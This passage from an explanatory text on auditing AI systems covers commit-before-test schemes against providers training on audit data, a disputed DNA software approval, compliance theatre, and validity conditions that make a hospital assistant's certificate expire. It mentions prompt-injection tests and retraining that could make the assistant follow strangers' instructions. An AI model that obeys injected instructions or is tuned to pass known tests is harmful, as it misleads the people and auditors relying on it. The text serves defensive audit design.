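Luck and colleagues analysed nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, three more would be if used with public test data, as their designers had suggested, and three resisted the attack. The remedy is for the provider to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test data. Luck and colleagues proved that a pass under such a scheme applies to new data from the same source, within a small error. An attacker's letters do not come from the same source as the test letters, so this guarantee would not cover an attacker who invents a new method.

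The hospital could follow the same order without cryptography. The contractor would hand over release 3.2, and the auditor would record its hash before anyone wrote the test letters. Next year's auditor should write new letters, because the contractor may have trained the model on the old ones by then, perhaps without intending to cheat.

### Following the rule and missing its purpose

Some organisations pass an audit honestly by doing what a standard requires, but the requirement does not achieve its aim. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. The software estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect's DNA were in the mixture than if it were not, and juries may hear the result. New York City's laboratory developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which a state commission approved in 2010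 after the laboratory ran validation tests.

In 2016, a federal judge let a defence expert read the DNA program's source code. Kirchner's article for ProPublica, *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques* (2017), reports that the expert found the program left some data out of its calculations, and that its users might not know this. The laboratory defended its work, and the discovery does not show that any particular result was wrong. But the approval was meant to let courts trust the program's figures, and someone could read it without learning how the program calculated them.

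Security rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a standard requires a person to review every security alert. At the regional service with 10,094 alerts a day, five people working eight-hour shifts could meet the requirement by spending about 14 seconds on each alert. An auditor who checked for a reviewer's initials beside each alert would find full compliance.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit conclusion applies to the system as it was when the auditor tested it, but a certificate often stays on a website for a year or more while the system changes. If each monthly update independently had a 5% chance of breaking something the auditor had confirmed, the chance that at least one of 12 updates would do so would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

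A report should therefore include validity conditions, which specify what has to stay the same for its conclusions to hold. For the hospital, these would include the hashes of the weights file, system prompt and tool permissions, as well as a final date. They should also list the events that require a new test:

| Event | Conclusion in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor retrains the model | Every conclusion about what the model does or has memorised | All model tests |
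| The assistant gets a tool for ordering repeat prescriptions | The hidden-instruction result, which covered only appointments | Attacks that aim at prescriptions |
| A new supplier gets access to patient records | Who can reach the data | Account and permission checks |
| Researchers publish a new kind of prompt injection | The hidden-instruction result, even though the hospital has changed nothing | Attacks of the new kind |

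Auditing every update is expensive. If a full audit costs $60,000 and the hospital updates the assistant every month, it would spend $720,000 a year. If it instead ran one full audit a year and repeated only the affected tests after the other 11 updates, at $4,000 each time, it would spend $104,000. But the hospital would need to know which tests each update affects. That is fairly easy when an update adds a user account but difficult when it retrains the model, because training on politer replies could conceivably make the assistant more willing to follow a stranger's instructions.

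Strict conditions could also make a system less secure. If every update invalidates the certificate, a company may put off an urgent repair until after an important sale. The hospital's auditor could allow the hospital to install security fixes immediately and complete the tests within, say, 14 days. Until the tests are complete, the auditor would mark the affected conclusions as provisional.

Someone also has to notice the change. The hospital's managers may not know that the contractor has adjusted the system prompt, and a contractor who wants to avoid another test has a reason not to mention it. The servers can calculate the hashes each night and send them directly to the auditor. If the hashes no longer match those in the report, the auditor can mark the certificate as out of date.
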